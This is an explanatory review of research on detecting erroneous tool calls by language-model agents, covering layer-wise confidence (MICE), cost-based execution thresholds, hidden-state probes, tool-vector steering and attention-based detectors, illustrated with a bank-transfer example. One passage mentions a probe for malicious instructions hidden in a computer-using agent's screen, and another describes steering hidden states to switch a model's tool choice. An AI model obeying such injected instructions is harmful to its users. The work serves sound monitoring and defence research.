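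3. A separate language model, DeBERTa, scores how similar each provisional call is to the final one. The measure, BERTScore, compares tokens by their meaning in context, so a near match earns partial credit. A model with 32 layers gives 31 similarity scores.
4. MICE multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the final call. It leaves out fixed formatting, such as the label "action input:", and anything written after the arguments.
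5. A small classifier takes the similarity scores and this product and estimates the probability that the call is correct.

The team trained two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and a random forest. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The random forest averages the results of 1,000 decision trees.

The product in step 4 is the summed log-probability score from the Oxford and Apple benchmark, converted back to a probability. Including formatting tokens in the product worsened its calibration, which is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found when they filtered out such tokens.

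At each position, the layers process the tokens the model has already written, so the provisional calls are not complete alternatives to the final call. For example, if an early layer favours the wrong function name, it still has the right name as input when it reaches the account number.

### Does a late change signal a mistake?

Suppose the model writes two transfers, each with a probability of 0.6. In one, the account number DE-4471 has ranked first since layer 20. In the other, DE-4417 ranked first until layer 31, and then the last layer replaced it. Subramani and colleagues expected the first transfer to deserve more trust, because a drastic change in the last few layers could mean the model had failed to determine the right call.

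Some change in the late layers is normal, however. In the provisional calls the researchers inspected, roughly the first two-thirds of the layers produced seemingly random text. Later layers produced text closer to the final call, but it still changed a good deal at the last layer.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested a similar idea on multiple-choice questions. Using a refined version of the logit lens, they found the layer where a model's top answer stopped changing and checked whether wrong answers settled later. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of the models in the MICE experiment, the correlation between settling later and being wrong was positive on all 17 sets of questions but ranged only from 0.047 to 0.363. At the highest correlation, the settling layer accounts for about 13% of the variation in correctness.

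These were one-letter answers, so the result may not carry over to tool calls. It suggests that the intuition is right about the direction of the effect, but that a late change alone would be a poor detector. MICE doesn't depend on the intuition being right, because its classifier learns from labelled calls how much weight to give each layer's similarity score.

### From the costs of mistakes to a threshold

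A probability is only useful for deciding whether to run a call if the system also has a threshold. Subramani and colleagues derive one from the value of each of four outcomes:

| | The call is right | The call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs it | *tp* | *fp* |
| The system holds it | *fn* | *tn* |

The letters stand for true and false positives and negatives. A "false positive" here is a wrong call that the detector missed and that therefore ran. A "false negative" is a false alarm, meaning a correct call that didn't run.

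If the call has probability *p* of being right, running it is worth *p·tp* + (1 − *p*)·*fp* on average. Holding it is worth *p·fn* + (1 − *p*)·*tn*. Running is the better choice when

*p*·(*tp* − *fn*) > (1 − *p*)·(*tn* − *fp*)

The left side is the expected benefit of running the call instead of holding it, and the right side is the expected harm avoided by holding it. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

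*p* > (*tn* − *fp*) / ((*tp* − *fn*) + (*tn* − *fp*))

In the simple case, a right call that runs has a value of 1, any held call has a value of 0, and a wrong call that runs has a value of −*c*, where *c* is the harm of a wrong call relative to the benefit of a right one. The rule is then to run the call if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). The team tested three values of *c*, and the table applies each to a call with an 80% chance of being right.

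| Risk | Cost *c* | Threshold | Expected value of running the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1/9 = 0.78 | Run |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Run |
| High | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Hold |

A bank could therefore use a low threshold for balance lookups and a high one for transfers. The harm from a wrong call can also depend on its arguments, since sending 25,000 euros to a stranger is worse than sending 25.

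The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If calls given a 95% probability of being correct are right 60% of the time, the high-risk rule still runs them, for an average loss of 3.0 per call (0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0).

The threshold also depends on the assumption that a held call is worth nothing, which Subramani (2026) lists as a limitation when looking back on the work in *Harnessing the Latent Space*. Suppose that holding a transfer means asking the customer, who always answers correctly, and that each question reduces the value of the outcome by *a*. Then *fn* is 1 − *a* and *tn* is −*a*, and the general formula gives a threshold of 1 − *a*/*c*, so more calls are worth checking when *a* is smaller. If *c* = 9 and *a* is a tenth of the value of a completed transfer, the bank should ask unless the call is at least 98.9% likely to be right.

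Some detectors set their threshold without considering the consequences of errors. Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed *T-Lens* to detect calls made when none of the available tools fits the request. It combines the model's uncertainty with a measure of how closely the hidden state matches directions built from words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable". They set the threshold to block 5% of the calls on requests that do need a tool. On BFCL, the method then stopped 52% of the inappropriate calls, compared with 35% for uncertainty in the output tokens alone.

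Whether that is a good trade depends on how common inappropriate calls are. If they make up 200 of 1,000 calls, the method stops 104 of them and blocks 40 necessary ones. Assuming the necessary calls were all correct, the method is a net benefit if *c* is above about 0.4. If only 10 of 1,000 calls are inappropriate, it stops about 5 of them and blocks about 50 necessary ones, which is a net benefit only if *c* is above 9.5.

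### Three Llama models and fifty APIs

The experiment used a synthetic dataset of English requests for 50 APIs. GPT-3.5-turbo had written the reference calls using feedback from running them. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B then wrote their own calls by greedy decoding. Each prompt contained eight worked examples similar to the request.

A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. For each model, the team trained a MICE classifier on 1,500 calls, 30 from each API. They used another 750 to choose settings and 750 for the final test.

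They compared MICE with the raw probability from step 4 and with two recalibrated versions of it. One sorts the training calls into 25 bins by raw probability, then replaces each new call's probability with the share of correct calls in its bin. The other uses kernel regression, which does much the same with a smooth curve instead of bins.

Recalibrating the raw probability made it about as well calibrated as MICE. Depending on the model, the smoothed calibration error was 0.184 to 0.312 for the raw probability, 0.027 to 0.050 for the two recalibrated versions, and 0.025 to 0.050 for MICE. The differences between MICE and the recalibrated versions were not statistically significant.

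Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions, so the team introduced a second measure, expected tool-calling utility. A correct call that runs scores 1, a wrong call that runs scores −*c*, and a call that is held back scores 0. The utility is the average score over all test calls. The table shows the results for MICE and for a third form of recalibration, a logistic regression that used only the raw probability.

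| Cost *c* | Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | Recalibrated probability | 0.356 | 0.239 | 0.233 |
| 1/9 | MICE, logistic regression | 0.356 | 0.239 | 0.232 |
| 1/9 | MICE, random forest | 0.356 | 0.248 | 0.237 |
| 1 | Recalibrated probability | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 1 | MICE, logistic regression | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| 1 | MICE, random forest | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
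| 9 | Recalibrated probability | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | MICE, logistic regression | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | MICE, random forest | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

At low risk the method hardly matters, because running nearly every call is close to the best policy. We can also use the near-identical scores to estimate how often the models were right. If a system runs every call and a share *s* is correct, it scores *s* − (1 − *s*)/9. A score of 0.356 implies that Llama 3 8B got about 42% of its calls right, and the other two models got about 31% right. All three are much weaker at tool use than the models in the Oxford and Apple benchmark, which got about 80% to 90% of BFCL calls right.

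The random forest's advantage was clearest at medium risk, where it was statistically significant for all three models. A detector that ran every correct call and no others would score 0.42 with Llama 3 8B and about 0.31 with the other two models. The random forest scored a little under a quarter of those scores.

At high risk, using the raw probability to decide which calls to run was worse than running none. Running every call with a raw probability above 0.9 produced average scores of −0.323, −0.579 and −1.528, while a system that never acts scores 0.

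The forest's high-risk scores are positive but tiny. The highest, 0.024 per call, adds up to 18 points over the 750 test calls, and the totals for the other two models are about 17 and 10. Each wrong call loses 9 points, so two more mistakes would have erased the gain for any of the models. The improvement over the recalibrated baselines was statistically significant for the two larger models but not for Llama 3.2 3B. Because the labels came from exact matching, a couple of labelling errors could also change these scores noticeably.

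A cost of 9 is also low for a bank. If a misdirected transfer costs 99 times what a correct one is worth, the confidence threshold for executing a call is 0.99. Checking that calls above that threshold are right 99% of the time would take many more than 750 test calls.

### Recalibration did most of the work

MICE improves on the raw probability by recalibrating it and adding information from the model's intermediate layers. At high risk, recalibration alone raised the score from −0.323 to 0 for Llama 3 8B, and the random forest added another 0.024. Recalibration therefore accounted for about 93% of the total improvement for that model, 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 99% for Llama 3.2 3B.

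That part of the gain came from stopping more calls, not from better distinguishing right calls from wrong ones. If a model is right 31% of the time and the recalibrated probabilities cluster around 31%, none reaches 0.9, so the system holds every call. Subramani describes the same collapse in the bin and kernel versions.

The layers matter more at medium risk. For Llama 3.1 8B, the raw probability scored −0.129, the recalibrated probability 0.016 and the random forest 0.072, so moving from the recalibrated probability to the random forest accounts for just over a quarter of the improvement. However, that move adds the layers and also changes the type of classifier. When logistic regression was used both with and without the layers, adding them raised the medium-risk scores by only 0.016 to 0.035, and the high-risk scores stayed at 0.

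A random forest trained on the raw probability alone doesn't make a fair baseline, because it performed terribly. Its calibration error was 0.158 to 0.186, and for Llama 3 8B it was slightly worse than that of the raw probability itself. But a forest trained only on the layer similarities, with no token probability at all, gives more convincing evidence that the layers contain useful information. Subramani and colleagues averaged utility over thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999, and on this measure it beat the recalibrated probability for every model:

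| Input to the classifier | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only (logistic regression) | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Layers only (random forest) | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Probability and first half of layers (random forest) | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Probability and second half of layers (random forest) | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Probability and all layers (random forest) | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

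The results by layer fit the original intuition less well. If late changes were the main warning sign, the second half of the layers should be far more useful than the first, but it was only somewhat more useful for the two larger models and slightly less useful for Llama 3.2 3B. A random forest using only the first half, where the provisional calls are mostly gibberish, still beat the recalibrated probability. In the trained classifiers for Llama 3 8B, the raw probability was the most important input, and the layer weights showed no obvious pattern.

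### Functions the classifier has never seen

One possible explanation is that the similarity scores partly identify which function the model is calling. A classifier with 30 training examples per API could then learn which APIs the model tends to get wrong. A list of error rates per API might capture some of the same information, but the experiment didn't include one as a baseline.

The test on new APIs is consistent with this explanation. Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 49 APIs, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 50. The random forest's average utility fell from 0.144 to 0.096 for Llama 3 8B, from 0.104 to 0.073 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.095 to 0.049 for Llama 3.2 3B. In the same test, the kernel regression scored 0.118, 0.063 and 0.057 respectively, and the team found no statistically significant difference between it and MICE.

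The paper presents this as generalization to unseen APIs, which is fair in that MICE still worked about as well as a recalibrated probability. The kernel regression also had a slight advantage over MICE because it had trained on calls to all 50 APIs. But these results don't show that the layers reliably help when a developer adds a new function. At high risk, the forest for Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.068 per call on unseen APIs, which is worse than never acting.

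MICE needs a moderate number of labelled calls. For Llama 3 8B, the kernel regression did best with up to about 150 training examples and then stopped improving. With 300, the random forest outperformed a kernel regression trained on all 1,500. A bank that adds a transfer function could start with a recalibrated probability and switch to MICE once it has labelled a few hundred calls.

### A cheaper way to use the layers

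Comparing the text from every layer is slow, because DeBERTa has to process about 30 provisional calls for each real one. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate that a query with MICE takes 40 to 50 times as long as generating the call alone. The estimate assumes that the model writing the call is no larger than DeBERTa, so the ratio should be lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

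Their replacement uses hidden states instead of text. It averages the hidden states over the call at each layer and measures how closely each average's direction matches that of the last layer's average. Another version gives the averaged hidden states directly to a random forest, much like the trained probes other researchers have used. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the forest took 0.00007 seconds per call, while the model took almost 16 seconds to write the call.

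They also replaced the utility measure with one that rewards a system for holding wrong calls. At threshold *τ*, a right call that runs earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong call that the system holds earns *τ*, and the total is divided by what a perfect detector would earn. On tool calls from six models, averaged over all thresholds, the scores were:

| Method | Average utility, where 1 is perfect |
|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.53 |
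| Same average accuracy for every call | 0.78 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0.78 |
| Similarity between layers, as a cheap stand-in for MICE | 0.83 |
| Hidden states used directly | 0.86 to 0.88 |

On this dataset, the recalibrated probability did no better than giving every call the same score, so it didn't help in choosing between calls. The similarities between layers did help, with different models and data from those in the MICE experiment, which supports the MICE result. Classifiers using the hidden states themselves worked better still. With Gemma 3 12B, they outperformed the recalibrated probability after training on 25 labelled calls, even when recalibration used 1,000.

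Both experiments scored calls written in response to a single request. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) studied coding agents that worked for up to ten turns. A classifier on the agent's hidden states, averaged over all its actions, predicted whether the whole task would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. Most of those actions had already run by the time the classifier had its input, so it can help decide whether to trust a finished task but can't stop the first bad command.

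## Classifiers on hidden states: the Amazon probe and the tool-vector study

MICE compares the text that different layers would produce, while a probe is a classifier trained on the hidden states. Healy and colleagues trained one on the last layer of three open models. It adds almost no time, but asking the model for the same call three times and checking for disagreement was more accurate.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to give the warning earlier, before the model writes any of the call. Their signal ranks wrong calls as riskier than correct ones, but on BFCL most of that ranking came from a quirk of the test set. A similar doubt applies to probes in general, because a probe can score well by detecting hard requests without picking up any information about the call.

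### A small network on the last layer

Healy and colleagues used conversations from Glaive, a public dataset of function calls, to build five assistants, one each for arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. As described earlier, the model wrote its own version of each withheld reference call for labelling. The researchers saved its last-layer hidden states as it did so and used them as the probe's input.

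They call this training unsupervised because no person has to label anything, but it still needs a reference call for every request. A bank's logs, for example, show only which transfers its assistant made, so the bank would first have to work out which ones the assistant should have made.

For the transfer to Anna Keller, the probe would use three parts of the last layer:

- the hidden state at the first token of `transfer_funds`
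- the average of the hidden states over all the argument tokens, including the account number and the amount
- the hidden state at the closing bracket, when the model has processed the whole call

Each hidden state in Qwen-7B contains 3,584 numbers, so joining these three vectors end to end should give one vector of 10,752 numbers. But the training details list only 3,584 inputs for this model, so the network behind the published results may have used a compressed version or a single average.

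The network has one layer of 512 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final unit combines the 512 outputs into a probability that the call is wrong. With 3,584 inputs, the network has about 1.8 million weights, and the team had only about 1,200 Qwen calls to train them on. To limit overfitting, they randomly switched off a tenth of the units during training and stopped when results on a separate set of calls no longer improved. They then tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the most balanced performance on those separate calls.

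At run time, the software collects the hidden states while the large model writes the call, runs the small network on them, and withholds the call if the score is above the threshold. This check doesn't require the large model to generate any extra text.

The choice of tokens seems to matter very little. On Qwen-7B's shopping calls, Healy and colleagues compared ten ways of turning a call's hidden states into one vector, and the AUROC ranged only from 0.716 to 0.721. A plain average scored highest, and the last token alone reached 0.720. They conclude that averaging over the sequence consistently beats using a single token, but a difference of 0.001 doesn't support that. The comparison also left out the exact three-part design above.

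### Asking three times was more accurate

The two baselines sample the same call three times and, like semantic entropy, assume that what a model makes up varies from one sample to the next. Non-contradiction probability (NCP) measures how well the function names and arguments agree, while semantic similarity measures how close the calls are in meaning. Precision and recall in the table are for detecting wrong calls.

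| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Probe | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| | NCP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| | Semantic similarity | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| | NCP | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.935 |
| | Semantic similarity | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.935 |
| Qwen-7B | Probe | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| | NCP | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| | Semantic similarity | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

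The baselines are more accurate than the probe for all three models, by 9 to 20 percentage points. The probe's advantage is that it needs less computation. Healy and colleagues say the baselines need five times as much, although they describe only three samples.

They also report that the probe has higher recall than the baselines for every model, but they calculate the two differently. In their comparison table, the probe's recall (0.86, 0.73 and 0.74) is averaged over correct and wrong calls, while the baselines' recall covers only wrong calls. On wrong calls, the probe has higher recall only for Qwen-7B, where two of every three flags are false alarms.

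The methods may not even have faced the same calls. A detector with perfect precision makes no false alarms, so all its mistakes are misses, and the share of wrong calls must be:

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall)

For GPT-OSS-20B this gives 0.05/0.21, or 24%, and the same calculation gives about 24% for Llama and 11% for Qwen. But in the probe's detailed results, 24% of the calls are wrong for GPT-OSS, 43% for Llama and 17% for Qwen, so only GPT-OSS matches. If the baselines had the same recall and precision on the probe's calls, NCP's accuracy would be about 0.89 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen, still well above the probe's.

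The baseline figures are suspiciously good too. A precision of 1.00 means that every flagged call was wrong, even though the models in the Oxford and Apple benchmark often varied their calls from one sample to the next. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared this probe with attention-based detectors on Glaive data and found that agreement among five samples performed close to chance for most models. Three of the four researchers behind the original probe worked on that comparison.

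### Is the probe better than no detector?

On the probe's data, a rule that never flags a call would have an accuracy of 0.76 for GPT-OSS, 0.57 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The probe is more accurate than this rule for GPT-OSS and Llama, but nine points less accurate for Qwen. Healy and colleagues describe no rebalancing of correct and wrong calls that would change this comparison.

Accuracy counts a blocked correct call and an executed wrong call as equal errors, but a bank would not consider them equally bad. The next table uses the probe's detailed results to estimate what would happen to 1,000 calls if the software blocked every flagged one.

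| Model | Wrong calls | Wrong calls blocked | Correct calls blocked | Wrong share of executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 243 | 129 | 23 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 430 | 262 | 103 | 26% |
| Qwen-7B | 167 | 103 | 200 | 9% |

Under the scoring rule from the MICE experiment, where a held call counts as zero, the Qwen probe is worth using if a wrong call does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct call does good. The threshold is about 0.4 for Llama and about 0.2 for GPT-OSS. For bank transfers, all three probes would therefore be better than executing every call, but none makes the calls it lets through safe enough to run unattended.

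Even these estimates may be too favourable. Healy and colleagues set aside 20% of the calls for testing, about 480 for GPT-OSS and Llama, but the counts in their detailed results add up to all 2,411. If the results include calls the network trained on, it will do worse on new ones.

### Better results from the middle layers

In a larger study, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found stronger signals with a simpler classifier. They ran 18 models on 750 BFCL requests each. For every fifth layer, they trained a separate logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the call, leaving out the models that got around 20% or more of their calls wrong.

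Probes on most of the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. The best layers were in the middle or somewhat later, so the last layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may be a poor choice. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion. Perplexity, which ranks calls in the same order as the average token score from the Oxford and Apple benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones.

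Yeats and colleagues also tested five of the smaller models on about 35,800 requests from Glaive and got AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98. The scores were only slightly lower when the only errors were wrong argument values, which is encouraging because a schema check misses most of those. The AUROCs are also far above the 0.72 that Healy and colleagues got for Qwen-7B's shopping calls from the same source. More training data and earlier layers could explain some of the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

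These high scores depend on training and testing with similar data. When the team trained probes for wrong values on Glaive and tested them on BFCL, or the reverse, the best AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75. A bank that trained a probe on public data and applied it to its own transfers should expect scores closer to the lower ones.

Transfer between types of error worked somewhat better. In one test, many of the probes trained on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors scored above 0.75 at detecting unneeded calls, invented names and wrong types.

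A detector with an AUROC above 0.80 can still raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of the wrong calls on BFCL, the probes on the smaller models had to flag 50% to 60% of the correct ones. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the average was about 34%. If 80 of 1,000 calls are wrong, a detector with that 34% rate catches 72 of them but also stops about 313 correct calls.

### A warning before the call exists

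All of these probes need a finished call. Wu and colleagues, from University College London and the company Holistic AI, asked whether the model's hidden state already indicates which tool it will choose at the end of the prompt. Their method works like this:

1. Collect two or three example requests for each tool.
2. Run the model on each request and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
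3. Average these states for each tool. The result is called a tool vector.
4. For a new request, measure how closely the direction of its hidden state matches each tool vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions.
5. Subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest. A small gap is a warning that the model may choose the wrong tool.

Suppose a customer writes "What about the money for Anna?" The similarity might be 0.95 to the `transfer_funds` vector and 0.94 to the `transfer_history` vector. The gap of 0.01 suggests that the request is ambiguous between moving money and looking up an old payment. For "Send Anna 250 euros", the similarities might be 0.97 and 0.91, and the gap of 0.06 would not be a concern.

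The method requires no training, and once the model has processed the prompt, computing the gap takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The gap covers only the choice of tool. It can't reflect an invented account number, because the model hasn't generated one yet when the gap is computed.

### Switching the tool by changing the hidden state

An ordinary probe shows only that a pattern in the hidden states correlates with an outcome. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the pattern affects the model's behavior, using an intervention called steering. They subtracted one tool's vector from another's, multiplied the difference by 0.7, and added it to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model then wrote its call as usual.

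With 15 made-up tools, there are 210 ways to steer from one tool to another. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the edited model wrote the full name of the target tool in 56% to 78% of cases. Unedited models did so in at most 1%. Random changes of the same size switched the tool in at most three of the 210 cases.

The conference abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* gives 77% to 100%. The current version requires the whole tool name to match, while the original scoring accepted a match at the beginning. Four of the 15 tool names start with `get`, including `get_weather` and `get_news`. An edit at the last layer changes only the scores for the next token, which is "get" for both of these tools, so it can't turn one call into the other.

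That limitation suggests that the edit may simply make the first word of the target's name more likely. This seems to be all it does at the last layer. To check earlier layers, the team built a second direction that only raises the score of the target's name. In the middle layers of the three models they studied most closely, the tool-vector direction switched more calls than the second direction. When they removed the part the two directions shared, at least 92% of the switches remained. So the tool vectors capture some of the choice before the model turns it into a word.

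Steering was less reliable with real APIs, where success ranged from 10% to 77% depending on the model and the list of tools. It also changed no argument values in 30 attempts to redirect a request from Tokyo to Paris while keeping the same tool.

The experiment suggests that tool vectors are involved in how the model chooses a tool. It doesn't show that a small gap means the choice is wrong, which would need a separate test.

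### How well the gap predicts a wrong tool

Wu and colleagues ran that test on 500 BFCL requests per model. They counted only wrong tool names as errors and left out answers that contained no readable call. The table shows approximate error rates for the quarter of calls with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest.

| Model | Wrong calls | Smallest gaps | Largest gaps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
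| Gemma 3 4B | 19 of 495 | 12 (10%) | 1 (1%) | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 496 | 9 (7%) | 0 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 469 | 4 (3%) | 0 | 0.74 |

The difference is large but rests on very few errors. For Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the conference abstract reports 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls at the smallest gaps as at the largest. In the current version, the 12B model makes no errors at the largest gaps, so its ratio can't be calculated.

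The study dropped a fourth model, Qwen 3 4B, because all 61 of its errors in an earlier version were artefacts. The model had reached its 200-token limit while still reasoning, and the extraction software picked the first tool mentioned in the unfinished reasoning. With a larger limit, the finished answers contained only three wrong calls.

Holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would catch 74% of the errors for Gemma 3 4B. That means stopping about 148 calls to catch 14 wrong ones. Precision is low mostly because the model rarely chose the wrong tool.

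The BFCL result has a bigger problem. Some tools appeared in only one request, so the team had no example requests from which to build those tools' vectors and used their descriptions instead. In about half the calls, only one tool on the list had example requests. A new request resembles other requests more than it resembles a description, so the gap in these cases was about four times as wide. The three models also made only one wrong call between them on these lists.

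So a wide gap often just meant that the list was an easy one. A rule that uses only whether at least two tools on the list have example requests, and nothing from the model, has an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, close to that of the gap. Within the harder lists, the gap's AUROC was 0.62, 0.63 and 0.51. Wu and colleagues report this and conclude that most of the BFCL ranking comes from differences between the lists.

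MetaTool, another benchmark, offers a fairer test. Each of its 995 requests comes with ten similar tools, all of them have example requests, and the models chose wrongly 25% to 28% of the time. The table gives the AUROC of the gap and of three alternatives:

| Signal | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the last layer, as on BFCL | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Difference between the two best first tokens | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
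| Request compared with tool descriptions, no access to the model | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gap at a middle layer, after the opening of the answer | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The gap works here for two of the three models. But the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens is more consistent, and it comes from probabilities the model computes anyway. The last row looks best, but the team chose that layer and position after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be confirmed on new data.

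On BFCL, the strongest signal was the difference in log-probability between the two most likely full tool names, which reached 0.84 to 0.89. Computing this difference requires the model to score every listed name, which added 138 to 446 milliseconds per request.

### Flagging is easier than repairing

If a small gap suggests that the model chose the wrong tool, the software could switch to the tool with the closest vector. On BFCL, this damaged more calls than it corrected. When Wu and colleagues switched the tool in the 10% of calls with the smallest gaps, they corrected 1 call and damaged 19 for Gemma 3 4B, corrected 5 and damaged 21 for Gemma 3 12B, and corrected 1 and damaged 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the flagged calls were already correct, and the tool vectors are least reliable where two of them are close together.

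Other ways of handling calls with small gaps did slightly better. On MetaTool, the team took the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps, showed the model its first answer and the top tools according to the vectors, and asked it to choose again. The number of correct calls rose from 711 to 726 for Gemma 3 4B and from 713 to 721 for Qwen 3 4B, but stayed at 743 for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also sent Gemma 3 4B's flagged calls to the 12B model, which raised the total correct from 711 to 736. Using the 12B model for everything got 754 right, so sending it only the flagged calls gave more than half of that improvement. Choosing the calls by the difference between first tokens worked just as well, with 740 right.

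These results are for single requests with a fixed list of tools. In a small test on 20 multi-turn airline tasks, the software replaced the model's chosen tool whenever the vectors indicated a different one and the schema allowed the change. Across five models, the success rate changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points. With so few tasks, none of the changes was statistically significant, but they give no reason to use tool vectors to correct an agent mid-conversation.

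### Does a probe detect the mistake or the situation?

The problem with the BFCL tool lists is an example of a general problem with probes. A probe learns whatever separates wrong calls from correct ones in its training data. If some kinds of request lead to wrong calls more often, the probe can get a good AUROC by recognising those requests. It would then give similar scores to a correct call and a wrong call for the same hard request, although the purpose of the check is to tell them apart.

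Yeats and colleagues' BFCL results are open to this objection. Their test set had 600 requests for Python functions, 100 for Java and 50 for JavaScript. Qwen3-8B got about 96% of the Python calls right but only 60% of the Java calls and 62% of the JavaScript ones. Going by the paper's accuracy figures, a detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript call and nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.78 for this model, and between 0.68 and 0.79 for the 14 models in the main analysis. The probes did better than that, but by much less than they beat the 0.5 expected from chance. Differences between programming languages can't explain the Glaive results, because all of those calls were in Python, but other cues could play the same role.

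One remedy is to train a second classifier on only the features of the request and measure how much better the probe does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for factual questions, with a baseline that uses the year, subject, length and keywords. Only the margin by which a probe beats this baseline is evidence of information inside the model. Neither Healy and colleagues nor Yeats and colleagues report such a baseline.

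Another remedy is to hold the request constant, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little across different questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they still distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question. A probe's overall score may therefore largely reflect question difficulty, even though the hidden states also contain some information about the particular answer.

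Wu and colleagues came closest to this kind of test for tool calls. They gave the models each MetaTool request twice, with the same ten tools in a different order, and looked at the cases where the answer changed. A signal that depends only on the request and the set of tools would be the same for both orders, so it should match both answers equally often. For Gemma 3 4B, the closest tool vector matched the answer given with the same order 172 times and the answer given with the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B, it matched each answer 76 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 92 and 80, which failed a criterion the team had set in advance.

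Gemma's tool vectors therefore seem to follow the model's own choice, or at least how it interpreted that particular list. For the other two models, the vectors may mostly reflect what the request means. A BFCL test supports that reading. A text encoder with no access to the model identified the right tool from the request alone 81% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for the tool vectors of the three instruction-tuned models in that test.

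A probe can have this problem even when its score is near-perfect. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe for malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees on screen. The probe separated attacked runs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but the AUROC fell to 0.489 when attacked runs were compared with scrambled controls. The probe had probably learned to detect that something unusual was on the screen.

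A probe that depends on the situation should also do worse when the situation changes. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary multi-step tasks were worse at ranking wrong calls than simple token uncertainty in every condition they tested. The difference was statistically significant only for one model under one type of attack, where the probe did worse than guessing.

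A probe that reads the situation can still help detect unneeded calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict from a model's hidden states whether a request needs a tool, even when the model then does the opposite. The study uses this prediction to set the opening words of the model's response, but a bank could also use it to detect errors. If a customer asks what a standing order is and the model writes a call to `transfer_funds` even though the probe predicts that no tool is needed, the mismatch is a good reason to stop the call. The probe would not help determine whether DE-4471 is Anna Keller's account.

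## Seven models compared: attention patterns, hidden states and token probabilities

Besides hidden states, a detector can use a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Noël and colleagues, from Devoteam, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, built detectors from these weights and compared them with a hidden-state probe on seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

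Both kinds of detector did well on the study's test calls, with AUROCs mostly between 0.85 and 0.97. There is much weaker support for the main conclusion, that the best detector depends on model size. In the study, token probabilities and repeated sampling barely beat guessing. This result conflicts with the Oxford and Apple benchmark and with an earlier paper by three of the same researchers.

### Turning attention into a graph

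When a model processes a token, each layer spreads a total attention weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. In the transfer to Anna Keller, much of the weight for the tokens of "DE-4471" might fall on the lookup result that contains the account number. If the model made the number up, there is no such result, and the weights may look different.

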